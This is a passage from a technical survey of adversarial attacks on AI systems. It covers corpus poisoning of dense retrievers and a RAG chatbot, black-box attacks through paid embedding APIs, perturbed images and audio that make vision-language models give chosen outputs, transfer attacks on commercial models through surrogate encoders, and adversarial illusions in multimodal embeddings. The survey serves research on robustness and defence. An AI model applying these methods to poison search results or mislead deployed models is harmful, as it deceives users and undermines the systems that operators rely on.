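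GASLITE changes the usual search in three ways. First, it swaps many tokens, instead of one, for each gradient calculation. In each round it picks 20 positions at random and goes through them in turn, testing up to 128 replacements at each and keeping the best before moving to the next. Second, it averages the gradient over 50 slightly different versions of the text. Third, it discards any candidate whose tokens would change when converted to text and back. Removing any one of these changes cut the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

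The first test was the easiest for the attacker, who knew the query and used one passage per attack. The researchers repeated it for 50 MS MARCO queries, using toxic statements as the messages. For five of the nine models, the table gives the share of queries for which the passage reached the top ten.

| Model | Message alone | Message and pasted query | Zhong and colleagues' search | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
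| E5 | 0% | 58.8% | 35.3% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | 0% | 56.9% | 27.5% | 100% |
| MiniLM | 0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | 0% | 96.1% | 49.0% | 100% |
| ANCE | 0% | 30.6% | 100% | 100% |

GASLITE's passages ranked first for every query on all nine models. The older search sometimes did worse than pasting in the query, mainly because it didn't check for altered tokens. A tester who relied on the older search would have concluded that GTR-T5 resists most attacks.

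The main test was closer to a real attacker's goal. The researchers chose eight concepts, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages, gave the attack half of the MS MARCO queries about each one, and measured its success on the other half. For Harry Potter, the message was that Voldemort was right all along, and one of the strings that followed it began "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy".

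Ten passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the eight concepts, on six of the nine models. On the Contriever models, a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen query. At least one of the ten passages reached the top 100 for nearly every query on every model. The passages are obviously odd to read, and a filter for unlikely text catches the basic version, but versions adapted to the filter get past it.

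Success fell sharply when the queries had no common subject, as expected from the geometry. The researchers gave the attack 25,000 varied queries and tested it on about 7,000 others. With a single passage, the attack reached the top ten for almost none of the test queries. With 100 passages, it reached the top ten for between 5% and 20% of them on most models.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated what a perfect search would achieve, by placing vectors at the mean of each group of queries without finding any text for them. In the test on concepts, GASLITE achieved most of that success on every model, so a better token search would add little against them. The spread of the queries and the competition from genuine passages still provide most of the models' protection, although a better way of grouping the queries might help the attacker.

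An attack on product searches succeeded despite competition from genuine passages. The researchers invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement promoting it as a phone that deletes your most important photos. They added ten copies to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real phones, and none of the ten copies appeared in the top ten results for any test query about buying a phone. When they added GASLITE's tokens to the copies, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of those queries. Before the attack, results about the iPhone had appeared for 77.5% of the queries, and around 115,000 passages in the collection mentioned the iPhone or Apple.

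They also tried the Harry Potter passages on a complete chat program, which looks up passages and gives them to GPT-4o-mini to write an answer. The program searched the seven novels, with the ten crafted passages scattered through the first book. It split the books into pieces in its own way, often joining a crafted passage to ordinary text. A crafted passage still reached the top three for 65% of 20 questions about how the books present Harry, and 35% of the answers turned negative about him. The message alone reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The test was small, but they had crafted the passages without using the novels or these questions.

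### Retrievers built on large language models

These tests mostly used small BERT-type encoders, but many of the best retrievers are now built on large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these newer retrievers and two older encoders. They had access to the models' weights and used the same basic search method as Zhong and colleagues. The table shows how often 50 crafted passages reached the top 20 search results. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each need facts from more than one passage.

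| Model | Type | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Older encoder | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | Older encoder | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | Language model | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | Language model | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | Language model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | Language model, for reasoning | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DIVER | Language model, for reasoning | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
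| ReasonEmbed | Language model, for reasoning | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

The retrievers built on language models resisted attacks better overall, but including Contriever in the comparison exaggerates the difference. DIVER was about as easy to attack on Natural Questions as BGE-M3, the other older encoder. On MS MARCO, both DIVER and ReasonEmbed were easier to attack than BGE-M3. Larger models in the Qwen3 family seem harder to attack. The success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% on the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 11.0% on the largest, with 8 billion.

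These low rates also depend on the attack's search method. On GTR-T5, the older search reached the top ten for only 27.5% of single queries, while GASLITE reached it for all of them. When Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) ran GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 model, its passages reached the top ten for every known query, and on single concepts the model was about as easy to attack as the average older encoder. Stella, a retriever built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly harder to attack.

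The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues (2026) spread 50 passages over every kind of question in a dataset, which is hard on any model that limits the length of its embeddings, and they used a weaker search. Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed at one query or one concept with a stronger search. The current evidence is that language-model retrievers make it harder to appear in everyone's results, but it doesn't show that they protect a particular topic. GTE's 0% is the most impressive result in the table, and also the one that most needs a test with a stronger search. (GTE-ModernBERT, which GASLITE attacked about as easily as the average model, is a different model with a similar name.)

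Retrievers can also fail without a planted passage, when a user words a query differently. Li and colleagues changed queries at random and measured how much worse the top ten results became. On MS MARCO, one misspelt word cut Contriever's score by about 42%, compared with 6% to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. Replacing one word with a synonym cut the score by 22% to 27% on every model, old or new.

Some of that drop may come from poorly chosen synonyms. In the paper's example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" became "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which a person would also find harder to understand. MS MARCO queries average only six words, so one bad replacement can remove much of the meaning. Still, training on a lot of text seems to have helped much more with misspellings than with synonyms. The changes were random, and an attacker who searched for the most damaging synonym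 would presumably do more harm.

### What the shape of the embedding space predicts

Some models spread their embeddings in all directions, while others crowd them into a narrow cone. A simple measure of crowding is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of random pairs of texts. It is close to 0 when the embeddings are well spread and can be much higher when they are crowded.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among models that use cosine similarity, GASLITE did better on those with more crowded embeddings. E5, whose embeddings are crowded, was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, whose embeddings are well spread. The square-root rule suggests that this is because a single passage can lie close to all queries when their average cosine to one another is high.

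The rule can't be a complete explanation, because ordinary passages in a crowded space also have high similarities, and the crafted passage still has to score higher than they do. On E5, the toxic statements with no added tokens never reached the top ten, even though their average cosine similarity to the unrelated queries was 0.685, compared with 0.016 on MiniLM. A crafted passage's success depends on how far it can outscore competing passages, which the average similarity measures only indirectly.

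Li and colleagues compared crowding with robustness on seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because its inflated embeddings would have distorted the result. On MS MARCO, the more crowded models were easier to poison (correlation 0.91) and less robust to synonyms (0.97) and misspellings (0.91). The links with synonyms and misspellings also appeared on Natural Questions, but the link with poisoning was significant only on MS MARCO. Poisoning succeeded there less than 1% of the time against at least four of the seven models, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between two or three vulnerable models and the rest. How evenly a model uses its dimensions and how strongly its layers can amplify a change were both poor predictors of robustness.

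Crowding may not be the cause of the weakness, because spreading the embeddings out didn't make a model more stable when its queries were reworded. Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty for similar embeddings, which cut the average cosine between random texts from 0.801 to 0.139 on a financial collection without making its search results worse. They didn't report poisoning the retrained model, so spreading the embeddings might still help against planted passages. For now, a low average similarity isn't evidence that a model is safe, although a high one is a reason to test it more carefully.

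### Attacking without the weights

All the attacks so far needed the model's weights. Passages made for one model almost never work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between Contriever and the closely related Contriever-ms, and no successes between different families of models. The 2025 rerun tried every pairing of seven retrievers, and most rates were 0.0%. The 2026 tests tried every pairing of eight, with 50 passages each, and every rate was below 1%. Almost no passages made for other models worked on Contriever, even though it is very easy to attack directly.

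This is much less transfer than between text classifiers, where word swaps made for one model often fool another. One likely reason is that the classifier attacks change part of a real text, while these searches build a string of loose tokens around the quirks of one model. Documents that are about the query are more likely to work on any retriever. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used ANCE to prepare false but on-topic documents and misled a system that searched with Contriever.

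A direct copy is also the weakest kind of black-box attack. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could first train a surrogate to imitate the target. They did not test this because it would be expensive for models of this size, and a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is.

The attack is simpler if the target's developer sells access to its embeddings. The attacker submits a sample of queries, averages their embeddings, and then submits versions of a passage to see which comes closest to that average. This needs no gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used TROPT to attack text-embedding-3-small, a proprietary OpenAI model with a paid API, in this way. They used a random search that replaces a short run of tokens at a time and keeps the best version it finds. For comparison, they ran GASLITE with full access to E5's weights.

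Both attacks added ten passages aimed at Harry Potter queries to the roughly 8 million in MS MARCO. These passages reached the top ten results for 72% of unseen queries on one model and 76% on the other. The test covered only 62 queries about one concept, so the gap amounts to two or three queries, too few to show which model is harder to attack. But the high success rates on both models show that hiding the weights gave the OpenAI model little protection.

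Transfer fails and this search succeeds because a string of loose tokens works only on the model that scored it, and the paid interface lets the attacker score strings with the target model itself. The attacker can test trial passages through an account with the same embedding provider, without sending them to the search system under attack. A company that rents a popular embedding model therefore can't rely on limiting or monitoring queries to its own search page, because the finished passages may be the first thing the attacker sends it.

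## Fooling models that take images or sound together with text

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture using the numbers its image encoder produces. An attacker who changes those numbers can change the answer without editing the question.

### From a changed pixel to a wrong word

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, uses a CLIP image encoder that divides a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 patches. Attention layers mix information between patches, so changing a pixel in one corner can affect the numbers for every patch. The connecting layer passes the numbers for all 576 patches to the language model in the same sequence as the question. OpenFlamingo, another open model, uses extra attention layers in its language model to draw on the image numbers, without putting the image into the token sequence.

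The language model then scores every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose it has written "A photo of a", and only two words have a realistic chance: "dog" with a score of 5 and "cat" with a score of 3. The probability of "dog" is 0.88. If the altered pixels lower the score for "dog" by 1.5 and raise the score for "cat" by the same amount, "cat" becomes the more likely word, with a probability of 0.73. The model then continues from "A photo of a cat", which makes later wrong words more likely.

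Most of the damage seems to happen in the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared LLaVA's image features for clean and attacked pictures just after the connecting layer. The features had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, although the pictures looked nearly the same.

### Three objectives

An attacker who wants any wrong answer lowers the probability of the correct text. If y is a correct caption, x the image and δ the change to it, the attacker maximises

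−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, question, x + δ)

within the perturbation budget. To get a particular sentence, the attacker puts that sentence in place of y and minimises the same sum. Both attacks use gradients from the whole model.

The attacker can also ignore the language model and attack only the encoder E. They move the image's embedding either away from the original, by minimising cos(E(x + δ), E(x)), or towards that of another image, by maximising cos(E(x + δ), E(x_target)).

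| Objective | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the correct text | Weights of the whole model, a question and a correct answer | Some other answer to that question |
| Raise the probability of a chosen text | Weights of the whole model, a question and the chosen text | That exact text, if the search succeeds |
| Move the image embedding | Weights of the encoder, or of a similar one | Wrong answers to many questions, with little control over wording |

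Attacking the encoder takes much less computation. In *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 300 steps against three small encoders took 57 trillion operations, or 0.19 trillion per step. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, and about as many again to carry the gradient back. For 600 tokens, that is roughly 17 trillion operations per step, about 90 times as many.

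Encoders are also easier to obtain, because developers reuse them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder. Someone with that encoder can attack both without having either language model.

### White-box attacks on captions and answers

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked a 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo with full access to its weights. They ran 500 steps of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Their smaller perturbation budget, 1/255, lets each colour value in an ordinary image file change by at most one level out of 255.

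They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions and gives more weight to rare sequences. Good models of the time scored above 100 on the COCO photographs, and human captions assigned to the wrong pictures scored about 3. The table shows their results alongside those of Malik and colleagues, who attacked LLaVA-1.5 for 100 steps.

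| Model and task | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 | not tested |
| OpenFlamingo, OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% | not tested |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.3 | not tested | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 56.3% | not tested | 11.7% | 8.1% |

LLaVA appears somewhat more robust only because the attack was weaker. When Malik and colleagues used several correct captions or answers as labels and attacked the images that had survived again at higher numerical precision, the scores at 8/255 fell to 1.6 for captions and 0% for questions. They made the model much more robust by replacing its encoder with one trained to resist attacks. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so we can't infer from its results how newer open models would do.

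Making a model produce an exact sentence is harder than making it err. After ten steps at a budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein had cut the caption score by more than half, but the model had not produced their chosen caption for any image. It did so for 12% of images after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

Longer sentences are even harder to produce, because the model's output can diverge from the target at each extra word. After 500 steps at 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared for 51.7% of images, compared with 4.0% for an eight-word false claim about vaccination. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 83.8%. The attack also worked better when the prompt contained four example images that the attacker could alter too, which raised the password message's rate at 1/255 to 86%.

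Three years later, Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks on LLaVA for 10,000 steps and got success rates close to 100%. They used only 25 images, with three chosen captions for each, but there is little sign that white-box attacks have become harder against models with ordinary encoders.

### CLIP as a classifier

To fool CLIP as a classifier, an attacker only has to change which caption's embedding is closest to the picture's. If the embeddings have length 1, the picture's preference for "cat" over "dog" is

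E(x) · t_cat − E(x) · t_dog = E(x) · (t_cat − t_dog)

where t_cat and t_dog are the caption embeddings. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to push the picture's embedding in the direction that leads from one caption to the other.

An attack can change which caption CLIP picks by changing the similarities only slightly. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog caption and 0.22 to the cat caption. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the dog caption gets 99.8%. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.26, the cat caption gets 88%.

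Attackers can also fool CLIP without any computation. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. While studying individual units in the network, they found some that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. CLIP learned from web images whose captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so those words were often a good guide to the caption.

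This attack sets no limit on how much the pixels can change, since anyone can see the label. The image is still an adversarial example because a person would call the object an apple.

*SCAM*, a 2025 benchmark of photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes, found that vision-language models still made this mistake, especially those with vulnerable encoders, and that larger language models reduced the problem. These results may not hold for the commercial models of late 2026, but a tester can check one with a pen and some sticky notes. The test should ask what the object is and offer both answers, such as "apple" and "iPod", because a model that answers "an apple with a label saying iPod" has made no error.

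### Changing the picture and the words together

Some systems take a picture and a text and measure how well they match, for example to find the right caption for a photograph. An attacker who can alter both is more likely to fool the system than one who can alter just one, but only if the two changes work together.

In an invented example, a picture's embedding is 40 degrees from its caption's, a cosine of 0.77. An attacker can turn the picture's embedding by 30 degrees and the caption's by 20. Turning only the picture's embedding away from the caption's widens the angle to 70 degrees and lowers the cosine to 0.34. Turning both in opposite directions widens the angle to 90 degrees and lowers the cosine to 0. But if the attacker prepares the changes separately and both embeddings happen to turn the same way, the second change undoes much of the first, leaving an angle of 50 degrees and a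 cosine of 0.64.

Models that match images with captions show a similar pattern. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports how often an attack pushed the right captions out of the top ten for photographs from the Flickr30k collection. On the model used to prepare the attack, changing words alone did this for 1.1% of photographs, and adding a separately prepared image change raised the rate to 44.6%. On three other models, the image change hardly helped, raising the rates from 0.9%, 6.2% and 8.6% to 2.4%, 6.6% and 8.7%.

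Coordinated changes to the image and caption transfer better to other models. The table shows results from the 2026 paper *Transform to Transfer* for examples prepared on a model called ALBEF. Each image could change by 8/255 and each caption by one word. An attack succeeded if the correct caption no longer ranked first.

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL, a similar model | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, image only | 93.7% | 24.3% | 10.7% |
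| Co-Attack, image and text | 97.1% | 39.5% | 29.8% |
| The paper's own method, image and text | 100% | 99.9% | 92.3% |

Co-Attack was an early method for coordinating changes to both inputs. Several other methods in the same comparison also alter both inputs but reach only 37% to 53% on CLIP, so the new method's jump to 92.3% must owe a lot to how it prepares its examples. Co-Attack's gain over PGD is therefore a better measure of what joint changes add.

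In some of these successful attacks, the model is right to rank the new caption lower, because it no longer describes the picture. The paper's published examples change "snowmobile riders" to "bike riders", a "pink dress" to a "turquoise dress" and a baseball "catcher" to a "pitcher". Limiting the attack to one word doesn't guarantee that the caption keeps its meaning, just as it didn't for text classifiers.

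### Sound

Researchers have studied sound much less than images. Of the 65 studies that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) surveyed in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio.

The best-known audio attack predates these models. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech, using its weights. DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each letter a probability in each frame. It then merges repeated letters and drops blanks, so both "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-tt" become "cat". The attack used gradient descent on the waveform to raise the combined probability of all the letter sequences that produce the target sentence. Each time it succeeded, it lowered the permitted loudness of the added sound and tried again.

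Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech worked for every recording and target sentence they tried. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high. The attack could insert up to 50 characters per second, one for each frame. But the altered recordings no longer fooled DeepSpeech after being played through a speaker and recorded again.

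Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, attacked newer models that take video, sound and a written question. They changed only the sound, and looked for a single noise that would cause wrong answers when added to many clips. On VideoLLaMA2, they tried six attack objectives separately, then combined. The table shows four of these attacks on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. The last column gives the strength of the original sound relative to the noise, in decibels. At 0 they are equally strong, and below 0 the noise is stronger.

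| Objective | Success rate | Sound relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the correct answer | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| Move the audio embedding | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Make the model attend more to the sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| All six combined | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

The headline figure of 96% comes from noise with about four times the power of the original sound. Even the quietest attack in the table adds noise nearly as strong as the recording, which a listener would almost certainly notice. Hussain and colleagues still describe some of the attacks as having low perceptual distortion, partly because the sounds' spectrograms look similar. Carlini and Wagner's noise was far quieter, but they made new noise for each recording.

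Loudness doesn't fully explain the attacks' success, however. The loudest noise in the table was the least successful, and noise designed to move the audio embedding worked much better with far less power. As with images, the encoder seems to be the best place to attack. The speech recogniser Whisper, by contrast, made more errors as distortion increased, whichever objective had produced the noise, so those results are better evidence of how it performs in noise than of how adversarial examples affect it.

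The noise's success also depended heavily on the kind of sound. The embedding attack made for AVQA succeeded on 12.9% of questions about musical performances. A version made for musical performances succeeded on 89.1% of those questions but on 2.3% of AVQA questions.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer poorly between models. They report that noise made on VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 3.6% and 4.6% of the time on two Qwen models, but this is weak evidence because the objective they used had succeeded only 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 itself. Their stronger embedding attack provides better evidence. It lowered the cosine similarity between clean and altered sound to 0.50 on its own encoder, but only to 0.75 and 0.70 on the Qwen encoders.

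### Reaching closed models through surrogates

An attacker usually doesn't know which image encoder a commercial model such as GPT or Claude uses. The standard approach is to choose a target picture and make the altered image resemble it to several open encoders at once, by maximising

(1/M) Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_target))

over M surrogate encoders. The hope is that a change that works on all of them relies on features that the closed model's encoder has also learned. The attacker then submits the image to the closed model and asks for a description.

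In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. With an altered picture of a bird, some answers only drifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

Using more than one surrogate helps a lot. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that have to respect price limits, reports success rates on GPT-4o of 13% and 16% with each of two surrogates alone and 41% with both. Adding a third and a fourth raised this only to 45%. The best surrogates also depend on the target model. CLIP-based encoders differ in the size of the patches they divide pictures into, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that surrogates with 32-pixel patches worked best on Claude 3.7, while those with 14-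 and 16-pixel patches worked better on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. A low success rate may therefore mean that the tester chose the wrong surrogates.

Random cropping was the other big improvement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. At every step, M-Attack crops a random part of the altered image, covering at least half of the image, and enlarges the crop to full size before comparing it with the target. The change then has to work at many positions and sizes, so it can't rely on exactly how one encoder's patches line up with the image.

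Without cropping, the altered image came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, so similarity on the surrogates doesn't reliably predict success on other models. Shifting or rotating the image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours instead of cropping it did not.

Colour changes may still help when combined with other methods. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) optimise each image under several brightness levels and colour balances, and also match groups of patches between the two pictures. Ordinary JPEG compression of the altered images, at quality 75, lowered the average success rate on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

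### Success rates by model and date

The table shows four tests with a budget of 16/255, 16 times the smaller budget in Schlarmann and Hein's tests. A language model again compares descriptions to determine success. The threshold is 0.5 out of 1 except in the first row. PRAF-Attack, which also matches features from the encoders' middle layers, comes from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*.

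| Attack and date | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, March 2025 (threshold 0.3) | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Claude 3.5: 29% |
| PRAF-Attack, May 2026 | GPT-5.4: 60.8% | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% | Claude 4.7: 76.5% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| PRAF-Attack with a learned start, November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 30.6% | Gemini 4 Argon: 44.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 63.9% |

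The rows differ in attack, pictures and scoring, so reading down a column doesn't show how robustness has changed. Comparisons within one study are safer. In the May 2026 tests, OpenAI's newer model was clearly harder to fool. PRAF-Attack succeeded on 92.5% of pictures with GPT-4o and 60.8% with GPT-5.4, while M-Attack succeeded on 68.1% with GPT-4o and 23.0% with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's newer model was easier to fool with PRAF-Attack, which succeeded on 69.2% of pictures with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7.

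A stronger attack can make the same model look less robust. In the same test, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 21.9% of the time, while Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 67.2% of the time. A developer who had tested only with M-Attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

The low figure for GPT-6.1 Sol probably reflects some real improvement. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, PRAF-Attack without the learned start had a success rate of 31.9% in November, 29 points lower than against GPT-5.4 in May. The November test was stricter or used harder pictures, since the success rate against InternVL3.5, an open model, was also about 10 points lower than against a larger version in May. Subtracting those 10 points leaves a drop of nearly 20, although two versions of one open model are a rough basis for the adjustment.

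Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network to propose a first version of the pixel change, which PRAF-Attack then improves. Across all their pictures, this learned start raised the success rate on the three closed models by 4 to 6 points. On six open models, with three surrogates, 50 steps from the learned start did slightly better than 300 from a random one (63.4% against 61.6%). Training the network takes a lot of computation, and with five surrogates it saves computation overall only for someone who attacks more than about 22,000 images. Without the network, current attacks take one to four minutes per image on a data-centre chip.

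### How much the scoring inflates these rates

The first row of the table shows how much the threshold can matter. M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o in a test on 100 pictures, where any similarity above 0.3 was a success. In the later test on 1,000 pictures, with a threshold of 0.5, the same attack scored 68.1%.

Li and colleagues also used a more concrete measure, labelling each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checking how many the description of the altered picture matched. The attack usually got something from the target picture into the description, but rarely the whole scene. On GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% at least half, and only 13% all of them.

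The measured success rate also depends on which model does the scoring. Shahgir and colleagues had two language models score the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. The scores were strongly correlated (0.94), but GPT-6.1 Terra's were on average 0.12 higher than Qwen3.8-27B's. On ImageNet photographs, PRAF-Attack's average success rate on six open models was 72.6% using Qwen's scores and 82.4% using GPT's. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, the rates were 53.6% and 68.6%.

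Inflated success rates don't mean that the attacks fail. Weak attacks get rates close to zero under the same scoring. COA, for example, scored 0.0% on all six closed models in the May tests, so the scoring model doesn't count unrelated descriptions as matches. The inflation comes mainly from partial matches, and reporting results at several thresholds would show it.

A looser test can count ordinary variation in a model's descriptions as success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses CLIP to score how well a model's description fits the picture, and counts an attack as successful if the score falls below the average for unaltered pictures. Around half of unaltered pictures would normally score below that average too. The paper also averages success rates over a range of thresholds, which compares attacks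 more fairly but still doesn't show how many descriptions were wrong.

Reported success rates depend on the budget as well as the scoring. When Li and colleagues reduced the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 and then 4/255, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 82% and then 26%. In Shahgir and colleagues' tests on open models, halving the budget cut PRAF-Attack's rate from 61.6% to 22.5%. A change of 16/255 is often visible as faint texture on smooth areas such as sky, so results at that budget don't show that an invisible change would work.

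An attack that makes a model describe the wrong scene also won't necessarily make it answer a specific question wrongly. *JECA^2* (2026) attacks models that decide whether a picture is a forgery and explain why. Its altered pictures changed the verdicts of GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, all now old, in 11.9% to 18.2% of the cases open to attack, compared with 2.7% for random noise. The paper doesn't treat this as a strong practical attack, but the comparison with random noise makes even these low rates informative. Tests of attacks that cause wrong descriptions could easily include the same control.

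## Fooling encoders that place several media in one embedding space

CLIP embeds pictures and captions in the same space. Later encoders added sound and other media, so one system can search, label or generate from any of them. An attacker who moves the embedding of a single input can mislead every system that uses that embedding.

### How pictures, sounds and text come to share a space

Meta's ImageBind has a separate encoder for each of six media: images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) trained it without examples that contain all six. They paired each of the other media with images, for instance by matching video frames to their soundtracks, and used a contrastive loss to pull the embeddings of each pair together. They took the image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version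 of CLIP, and left them unchanged, so the other encoders learned to map their inputs into the embedding space those two already shared.

A recording of barking therefore ends up near pictures of dogs, which are already near the word "dog". ImageBind was trained without any pairs of sounds and text, but it still matched sounds to the right name from a list of 50 in 66.9% of cases.

Classifiers, search engines, image generators and chatbots can all use these embeddings. If E is the encoder and D is the system that uses its output, the result for an input x is D(E(x)). D never receives x itself, so if an altered dog picture has nearly the same embedding as the words "a classical concert", D will tend to treat the picture as a concert. The attacker doesn't need to know what D is.

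### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call such inputs adversarial illusions. The attacker chooses an input x in one medium and a target y in another, and uses projected gradient descent to minimise

1 − cos( E₁(x + δ), E₂(y) )

where E₁ and E₂ are the encoders for the two media and δ is a change within the perturbation budget. Since the target can be a sentence, the attacker doesn't have to find a picture of what they want the system to see. The system under attack doesn't have to accept text either. An app that describes photographs aloud takes only images, but an attacker can still aim a photograph at a sentence.

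The researchers gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random wrong label as its target. The table shows the results on ImageBind.

| Photograph | Text | Average cosine | Classified as that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Its own label | 0.29 | 67% |
| Unaltered | The attacker's label | 0.09 | 0% |
| Changed by up to 1/255 | The attacker's label | 0.57 | 93% |
| Changed by up to 4/255 | The attacker's label | 0.87 | 100% |
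| Changed by up to 16/255 | The attacker's label | 0.96 | 100% |

Even with the smallest change, ImageBind matched altered photographs to the attacker's label more reliably than it matched unaltered ones to their correct labels. With a maximum change of 0.05, every altered sound recording also got the attacker's label, and 99% retrieved the attacker's caption in a separate test.

A classifier that didn't use ImageBind labelled 77% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 85% of the originals, and never gave the attacker's label. Comparing the labels from two unrelated encoders could therefore expose an illusion, unless the attacker designs it to fool both.

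Image and text generators were harder to fool than classifiers. A classifier gave the attacker's label to 64% of the pictures that an image generator made from the altered photographs' embeddings. The generator was poor even without an attack, since only 42% of the pictures it made from unaltered embeddings got the right label.

To test text generation, the researchers altered thermal images so that their embeddings would match that of the sentence "A criminal with a gun", then asked a chatbot built on ImageBind to describe them. GPT-4o judged that 68% of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, while none of the descriptions of the original images did. (The paper's prose gives 64%, but its table and Zhang and colleagues' conference slides give 68%.) A description can be unsafe without mentioning a criminal or a gun, so this only loosely tests whether the attack reached its target.

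In a test without access to the weights, fooling a generator required a closer match than fooling a classifier. A random search that used only ImageBind's outputs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.26. This fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but none of the generated pictures got the attacker's label. Running every search for the full 100,000 queries raised the average similarity to 0.37 and the success rate on generated pictures to 38%.

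The same search fooled a classifier built on Titan, a proprietary Amazon encoder, on 30% of 50 images. When the search started from illusions prepared on open encoders, it succeeded on 42%, at a cost of about a dollar per image. The difference is only six images, so it may be due to chance.

Illusions made on an OpenCLIP encoder fooled ImageBind every time, but ImageBind's own image encoder comes from OpenCLIP, so this was close to a direct attack. When the two encoders had different architectures, at most 1% of the illusions transferred.

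*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports that cleaning inputs with a generative model cuts the attack's success on ImageBind to near zero. Defences like this need testing against an attacker who expects them. For example, JPEG compression cut the success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but illusions designed to survive compression raised it to 88%.

### Why an altered picture can be closer than a genuine one

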